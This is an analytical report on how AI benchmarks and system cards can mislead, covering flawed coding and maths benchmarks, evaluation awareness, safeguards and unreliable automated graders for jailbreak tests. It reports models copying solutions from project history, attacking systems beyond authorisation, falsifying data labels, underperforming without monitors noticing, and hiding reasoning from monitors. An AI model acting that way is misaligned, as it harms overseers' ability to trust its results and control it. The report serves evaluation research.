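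Memorised solutions could explain this. A model trained on the human fix can reproduce the function name the tests expect, and OpenAI's work with GPT-5.2 shows that models do reproduce such details. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's analysis, Anthropic recalculated the scores of Mythos Preview and other models after filtering out problems that the models seemed to have memorised. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead however strict the filter was. This is evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the lead. It is weaker evidence that memorisation doesn't explain passes on the flawed problems, because a model needs to have memorised only one function name to pass some of them, and a filter could easily miss that.

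The flaws may not block every correct answer. OpenAI described the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and acknowledged that some models might think of creating "get_annotation" unprompted. A model that closely follows a project's naming habits will sometimes choose the same name as the original developer. A thorough model may notice the two related bugs in SymPy and fix them too. Such models deserve some credit, although the benchmark isn't supposed to measure guesswork.

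A model might also find the answer during the test, because a project's later history contains the human fix. Epoch AI therefore deletes that history and blocks internet access when it runs the benchmark.

The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, all of which may be partly right. Models can score above 83.6%, which is the most they can earn from problems in which OpenAI found no fault. Any points above that must come from passing flawed problems, so the difference between 88.6% and 95.0% is very hard to interpret as a difference in programming skill.

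### Would maintainers merge the patches?

A patch that passes the tests may not be one a project would use. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the 500 issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

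METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that rate to adjust models' scores for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not resolve the issue. The results were similar when METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

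METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, since they had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also found that scores from maintainers improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but called this weak evidence because the result changed with the choice of models.

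Newer models still show a gap between working code and well-designed code on another benchmark. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports results for a test by the data company Snorkel AI that scores code on both. GPT-5.5 produced working code for 56.8% of tasks, the highest of four models, but only 15.9% of its solutions also met the design standard, the lowest of the four. Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1% on the same two measures and took first place. Snorkel AI chose the design standard, so the size of the gap partly reflects its preferences. The change in order still shows that ranking models by tests alone may not predict which one writes the code a team would prefer.

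In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, and METR found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the 27 issues they covered. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 27 is about 1% to 18%, far below the 59.4% from OpenAI's audit.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model could not solve reliably, while METR's five models included weaker ones, which fail many problems because their patches are wrong. The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject a working patch, and METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a patch, which takes more than the patch working. METR's result suggests that most patches that fail the benchmark should fail, even if the tests for many of the hardest problems reject working patches.

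### SWE-bench Pro, recommended and retracted

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro's tasks also come from the history of real projects, but are longer and more realistic. OpenAI had run the same contamination check on it and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete human fix word for word. OpenAI had not yet audited SWE-bench Pro's tests in the same way.

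OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its review of the benchmark, which came after the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

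Many of the faults had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. The review also found tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes, which makes models look better than they are. Reviewers had the most trouble agreeing on this fault, which the engineers gave as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

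Without the tasks whose tests check too little, which are easy to pass, about 170 broken tasks remain by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%, but here too the best model had already scored higher, at 80.3%. Some models may have found the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the solution from a project's history.

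Replacing the benchmark changed the firm's ranking of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither model had changed.

### Keeping the scores under a label

Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026, about six months after OpenAI's audit, and kept the scores on display. Epoch AI doesn't define the label on the benchmark's page or in the FAQ for its benchmark hub. The FAQ contains general cautions about contamination and settings, but no criteria for applying the label.

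The page also still gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate, made by Brand and Denain in June 2025, that 5 to 10% of the problems have errors. They found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the public leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 to be invalid. They got an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark by applying that proportion to all 85 problems, and 10% by also applying it to problems that only one or two of the entries had solved.

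Brand and Denain judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound, but OpenAI's 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, even though OpenAI reviewed only part of it. The two teams may have used different standards to separate difficult problems from unfair ones. A reader who sees "Flawed" beside "5-10%" can't tell whether Epoch AI still stands by its estimate, or whether the label refers to faulty tests, contamination or both.

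Keeping the scores has advantages. Epoch AI runs the models under documented conditions and publishes logs of their attempts, so readers can compare models and inspect individual answers. The flaws hardly matter when the gap between two models is large. Models that score 60% and 40% are 100 problems apart. Even if the stronger model had passed all 82 flawed problems and the weaker model none, the stronger one would still be ahead on the sound problems. A gap between 92% and 88% is only 20 problems, and flawed problems could account for all of it, but the same label covers both comparisons.

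A second score that leaves out the flawed problems would tell readers more. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems, so both have an official score of 80%. The first passes 10 of the 82 flawed problems and 390 of the other 418 (93%). The second passes 60 of the flawed problems and 340 of the others (81%). Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that leaderboards should publish their audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Such a subset would still include problems that models had memorised, unless someone removed those too.

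Anthropic's filtered scores for Mythos Preview are based on a similar idea. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Anthropic's choices also varied with what it could measure. For a test of reasoning about charts, Anthropic wrote altered versions of 100 questions, found that models did slightly better on them than on the originals, and reported the original score. It left out its result on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, because it couldn't estimate the effect of contamination.

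### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI handled FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, differently. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said that it believed most of the flags were correct and would publish corrected scores after human review. Readers could therefore learn the rough size of the problem, how Epoch AI had found it and what would happen next, which they can't learn from the word "Flawed".

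The corrected version followed a month later. In *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 338 that remain, 43 belong to Tier 4, the hardest level. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version.

Scores rose after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's posts. This would be expected if the errors penalised all models about equally. Epoch AI retested a selection of notable models and kept the old version available. Readers can compare the retested models on the corrected problems, but they can't compare the other models' old scores with the new ones.

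Repair was more practical for FrontierMath than it would be for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI controls the FrontierMath problems, and each has a definite answer that a program can check, so a mathematician can often fix an error by correcting the question or the answer. All but 12 of the problems are private, whereas every problem in SWE-bench Verified is public, and rewriting its tests would not undo models' exposure to the solutions. Correcting FrontierMath's problems does not address another weakness, which Epoch AI discloses, that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

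### Stopping the scores

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it explained why in more detail than Epoch AI gives for its label. OpenAI published how many problems it reviewed, what kinds of fault it found and why it distrusts high scores. Without OpenAI's own score for each new model, however, readers will find it harder to compare that model with older ones or with rivals whose developers still report the benchmark. Independent evaluators can supply some of the missing scores, because the problems are public and anyone with access to a model can test it on them.

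OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision. The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a developer's rivals look better than they are. By June 2026, Claude models held the top places on the leaderboard that Digital Applied describes, and OpenAI's coding agent gained when Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro. A developer that can choose which benchmarks to retire could retire the ones it does badly on.

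There are still reasons to take the audits seriously. OpenAI used its own model as its first example of contamination, and it retracted a recommendation it had made only five months earlier. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, which don't sell models, also came to distrust the two benchmarks. A stronger safeguard would be to agree in advance on the grounds for retiring a benchmark, as *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes.

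OpenAI did not name a successor to SWE-bench Pro, but it asked for new benchmarks in which experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models, instead of adapting them from old pull requests. It had found the faults in SWE-bench Pro only after recommending the benchmark to the rest of the industry. OpenAI also uses coding results in its own decisions about safety and release.

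## How system cards report evaluation awareness and other confounds

A system card contains dozens of results, and the developer decides where to mention the weaknesses of each. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-sharing site Hugging Face while working on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would do something similar, using the benchmark's hardest problems and planting a second answer on nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack.

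According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Alongside the result, OpenAI warns that a zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", partly because the test involved only two planted services. In its launch post, OpenAI cited what appears to be the same test, with rates of 48% and 0%, to support calling Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI mentioned there that Sol ran without production safeguards, but left out the warning about Astra's zero.

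### Where developers put their warnings

Developers report weaknesses in the summary at the front of a system card, beside a result, in a separate paragraph on limitations, or in the change log, which lists corrections made after publication. The table gives examples from OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 cards and an older example from Google DeepMind. The older example comes from Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), which criticizes the company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind may have changed its practice since.

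| Model | Known weakness | Where the developer marks it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The model often recognises tests | Front summary, without figures; figures in the alignment section |
| GPT-6 Astra | A zero rate comes from one narrow test | Beside the result |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safety prompts are harder than normal use | Beside the results |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested the model only in simulations | Separate paragraph on limitations |
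| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI ran a health test with wrong settings | Change log, and a dated note above the scores |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Agent tests ran without production safeguards | Front summary |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model mentions being tested more than earlier models did | Front summary |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The model found some answers by unintended routes | Change log |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Biology scores have no human comparison or stated danger level | Not marked, according to Stein-Perlman |

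The captions of OpenAI's tables mostly give the measure and whether higher or lower is better, so anyone who copies a table loses the warnings in the surrounding text. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of failures does not establish reliability, so people who read the card at launch saw a shorter warning.

Anthropic puts some warnings in the summaries of its system cards, where most readers will see them. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its executive summary that Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In the summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that spoken evaluation awareness was "significantly higher than in prior models".

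### What a model writes about being tested

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Evaluators search the chain of thought, usually with another language model, for remarks that the task looks like a test. Researchers call such remarks verbalised evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used this method with OpenAI in September 2025 to study covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against such actions, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. They also followed an experimental training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training, and the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model can therefore get better at spotting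 tests as a by-product of becoming more capable.

Apollo and OpenAI then altered models' reasoning to add or remove awareness of being tested. Covert actions became rarer when they added it and more common when they removed it. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests, in which case the rate in real use would be higher.

Newer models more often say they think they are being tested. When Apollo tested Astra before release, the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest effort was 27.7%. OpenAI's own rates were lower, at 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol, because it used ordinary coding tasks from its own staff, while Apollo used scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The two sets of figures can't be compared, but in both, the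 newer model had the higher rate. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Just telling Astra that a monitor was reading could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. If a future model mentions tests less often, evaluators won't know from that alone whether it recognises fewer tests or mentions fewer of those it recognises.

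The method can also overstate the problem, because a model may remark that a task looks artificial and then behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI therefore counts "metagaming", which is any reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring, separately from "oversight gaming", in which the model also seems to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to show. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, make this distinction from the chain of thought, and acknowledges that such a judgement can't establish cause. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which models metagame much like contaminated ones.

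### What a model's internal states show

Researchers can look at a model's internal activity to check whether it is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. A common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect the pattern of activity that accompanies an idea, such as "this is a test".

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic now uses internal readouts on its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there is no sign of awareness, and 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the awareness isn't connected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or higher means the readouts connect awareness to a concrete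 choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages may understate the share of tests that each model recognised, because a model that recognised a test and ignored the fact would score below 6. If the judge is accurate, Mythos 5.2 recognised at least 43% of its tests and possibly many more.

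The score also leaves out the direction of the effect. Awareness has shaped a model's choice both when the model tells the user "this looks like a test" and when it hides bad behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers can't adjust the audit results for it. The same problem affects the results for Opus 5.5. Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had achieved the best audit scores of any model to date, and added that its alignment testing "still has limits". It did not mention in that summary that awareness seemed to have shaped the model's choices in over a third of the transcripts.

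### Making tests more realistic

Another approach is to vary how much a scenario looks like a test and see whether behaviour changes. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn. A language model simulated the tools, such as the file system, and could run code in a reconstructed workspace.

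To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time. If the simulation were perfect, Sol could only guess, and would be wrong about 50% of the time. The result is good evidence that the simulation seemed realistic to Sol, but Astra may detect differences that Sol misses.

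OpenAI's monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. The fall was about 57% when OpenAI counted only the tasks on which neither model had voiced awareness of being tested, so Astra's improvement isn't explained by its behaviour on tests it openly recognised. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, where Astra reveals less than Sol, so some of the fall could come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

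### Suppressing the signal of being tested

While a model runs, researchers can also weaken its internal signal that it is being tested, a technique called steering. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. Yalvaçer suggests in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the card's most innovative feature may be its combination of reading internal states, measuring evaluation awareness and discussing the limits of oversight.

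According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a reader's notes on the card, the steered model cooperated more with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally do. This suggests that it resisted misuse partly because it was aware of being evaluated, but that most of its advantage over the older models had other causes.

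Steering has its own weaknesses. A pattern that researchers label "test awareness" may also carry general caution, so suppressing it could make the model more compliant by reducing that caution. The model may also recognise tests in ways the researchers haven't found. Across six steering conditions in Anthropic's experiment, misbehaviour was generally higher where awareness was higher. The opposite would be expected if awareness simply made the model behave better, but six conditions are too few to establish how awareness affects behaviour.

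### Ten failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 test runs and recognises 40% of the runs as tests. That makes 10 failures, 400 recognised runs and 600 unrecognised ones. Let q be the failure rate in recognised runs and u the rate in unrecognised runs. Then:

0.01 = 0.4q + 0.6u, so u = (0.01 − 0.4q)/0.6

The two totals alone don't fix u, because they don't show where the failures occurred.

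| Failures in recognised runs | Failures in unrecognised runs | Rate in unrecognised runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.9% to 3.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 2.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.6% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs and recognises the test in 40% of them. If it always behaves well when it recognises the test, it misbehaves in 1.7% of the unrecognised runs, two thirds more than the headline figure. If it misbehaves only because it believes the scenario isn't real, that rate is zero. An evaluator with the transcripts can count the failures in each group and publish both rates, but readers who see only the 1% and 40% figures can't work them out.

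Even the correct row of the table may not give the failure rate in real use, because the evaluator may have missed some runs in which the model recognised the test. If the model recognised 200 of the 600 runs as tests without saying so, and behaved well in all of them, the 10 failures came from only 400 unrecognised runs, a rate of 2.5%.

The unrecognised runs are also not a random sample. A scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive looks more like a test than a request to tidy a spreadsheet does. If the strongest temptations are the easiest to recognise as tests, the 600 unrecognised runs contain few of them, and their failure rate is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a strong temptation in real life.

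Test scenarios also contain far more temptations than ordinary work does. If one real task in 1,000 offers a comparable temptation, a 1.7% failure rate in tests implies about 17 failures per million real tasks. A model that handles ten million tasks would still misbehave about 170 times.

### Declining to interpret a result

In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% for Sol (36 of 100). Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. Because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested, and because the time was short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

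This caveat is unusually strong, because OpenAI printed the evaluator's view that the result shows little in the same section as the result itself. Astra still clearly did better than Sol on this test. Suppose Astra recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and never falsified a label in those. Its rate in the other 5,000 would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. Its rate in the runs it didn't recognise would match Sol's 36% only if it had recognised all but about 47 of them. However, Apollo's objection still applies to any claim about how Astra behaves outside tests.

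AISI worried about the opposite, that awareness made Astra look worse than it is. It gave Astra hard hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

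Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. AISI wrote that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test is "notably weaker evidence" that it would attack in the real world. AISI didn't dismiss the result, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then acted outside their limits. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

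### Corrections after publication

Some weaknesses are discovered only after a system card is published. When Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, it faced a small version of METR's problem of how to count cheated runs.

Using an improved detection system, Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes in its best single-agent run. It marked all three as wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents working together, it found 11 such answers, blocked the leaks and reran the problems. The agents still solved 8 of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%, so marking the single agent's answers as wrong without a rerun was probably a little harsh.

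Anthropic's change log gives the old score, the new score and the reason for the change, so readers can judge how much the error mattered. OpenAI gave less detail when it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, 19 days after release. Its note cites a "misconfiguration" but doesn't give the old results or explain what was wrong with the settings.

Developers sometimes correct a claim without changing the reported numbers. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the first version could have taken the result as evidence about safeguards that the exercise didn't test.

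### Do the results support the safety claims?

A system card can describe every flaw in a test and still not explain why the result means that the model is safe. Stein-Perlman criticized OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for this in 2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It did not say which result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

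Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed instead of one and got about 0.72. The second figure is closer to what a determined user would get, since they could try again and pick the best result. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests require much less memory and sustained learning than real projects do.

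Anthropic now gives more of its reasoning. It said that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Readers can therefore see what kind of progress would matter, but not how much would be needed to cross the threshold. Reasoning by comparison also makes each conclusion depend on the one before. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it probably misjudged Opus 5.5 too, and a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one.

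In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the biology threshold, but asks what higher result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, though no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would reveal in time when a later model crosses the threshold.

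Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic argued that the model fell short of the threshold partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to show whether the pace has doubled. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that models had saturated the autonomy tests and that Anthropic was relying on general impressions instead.

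To assess claims about a model's alignment, Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, proposes measuring how well the model could evade an audit. If a model often knows that it is being audited and can hide its intentions, an audit that finds no problems is weak evidence of alignment. OpenAI has published some of the measurements this would require, and found that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol overall. But the evidence for that comparison comes largely from tests that an unsafe model could pass if it could evade monitoring.

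### Before and after safeguards

In a product, filters may block dangerous requests and monitors may stop harmful actions, so a model can score differently there than on its own. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test models both with and without these safeguards. Together, the tests show whether the safeguards work and what an attacker could get if they failed. When they reviewed the main developers, they found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for o1, Anthropic only tests without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

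A small experiment by Bowen and colleagues shows that testing what models know can miss differences in how often they comply with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they instead used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

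OpenAI reports both conditions for some of its tests of Astra. In simulated office work, for example, it measured how often models caused unintended harm, such as leaking data, both with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

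Astra is safer in both rows, but its lead shrinks from 15.4 points to 5 once both models have the policy. The first row is better evidence about the models themselves, and the second is closer to what users experience. OpenAI ran most of its other alignment tests without the full set of safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with protections in place. It labels these conditions in the text, but readers have to keep track of them when comparing results across sections.

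Anthropic's cards also cover several versions of a model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested resistance to malicious requests on the model without production safeguards, and the ability to run a covert influence campaign on a variant with reduced safety training. Neither test measures the product customers use, but the variant gives a better estimate of the worst case because refusals would hide what the model can do.

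The difference between model and product is especially large for Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. A test of Fable with its safeguards on can therefore partly measure the older model.

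Outside evaluators had this problem with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they had to choose between a "pure" score for the model itself and a "practical" score that included refusals and substitute answers. When they used Anthropic's coding tool, they had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

Suppose Fable's safeguards block 20 of 100 tasks, Fable solves 72 of the other 80, and the older model solves 10 of the blocked ones. The pure score is 72 out of 80, or 90%. The practical score is 82% if the evaluator counts the older model's answers and 72% if the evaluator counts blocked tasks as failures. The 90% may overstate Fable's ability, because the safeguards are likely to block the tasks that most resemble a real attack, and those may be harder than the rest.

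## Attack success rates and the errors of automated graders

Developers often summarise how well a model resists misuse with an attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts (requests written to get past the model's refusals) that draw a harmful answer. Tests can produce thousands of answers, so an automated grader usually decides which ones are harmful, and its mistakes affect the reported rate.

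The rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single graded answer. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The requests can also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests about politics from another published test that were supposed to break OpenAI's usage rules, and found that only one clearly did.

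### Changing only the grader

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and answers fixed and changed only the grader. They used Garak, an open-source program that tries many kinds of attack on a model and reports the success rates. They collected about 23,000 answers from three models across 25 categories of attack. Most of Garak's own graders look for fixed words or patterns, such as a refusal phrase. Erez and colleagues had a language model, Grok-4.1, grade the same answers again.

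The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. The success rates may have differed by less than this, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If two graders disagree on 20 answers in 100, but each flags ten that the other passes, they report the same rate.

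To check which grades were right, Erez and colleagues compared them with GPT-5.2's. One of them also labelled 200 answers by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of those labels. In the 22 categories, Garak's graders agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers and Grok-4.1 agreed on 89%, although Garak's graders did better in four categories. Grok-4.1's lead may be partly because it makes some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.2.

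Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate could be off by as much as 33 percentage points in either direction. This worst case assumes that all of a grader's errors in a category shift the rate in the same direction.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, used human labels throughout. The researchers tried 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, on four open models with five attack methods. An automated grader screened the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful, rating each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted 3 or more as harmful, even if the information was wrong, and compared these labels with the verdicts of four other automated graders.

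The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The first is right, because the team labelled 2,370 answers itself and an outside service labelled another 4,272. More importantly, the paper swaps two percentages, giving 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably correct, since the paper also reports that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before, which would be impossible if 78% of the answers had scored 3 or more. Only about 22% of the answers that the screening grader had flagged were therefore harmful.

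The team tested the other four graders on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was only slightly better, at 53% or 57% (both figures appear in the paper). Accuracy varied with the attack method and the kind of harm, and answers from smaller models were slightly harder to grade. The effect of the model also depended on the attack. On answers to undisguised requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's grader ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for the larger Gemma-27B.

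Changing the cut-off for what counts as harmful would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, gives each answer a score, and it would score a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack method. Combining graders didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Three of the graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other graders got wrong.

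Limiting the test to the 41 requests that graders handled best raised average accuracy to 70%. The team offers these requests as a more reliable benchmark, but a test built this way may leave out harms that are hard to recognise.

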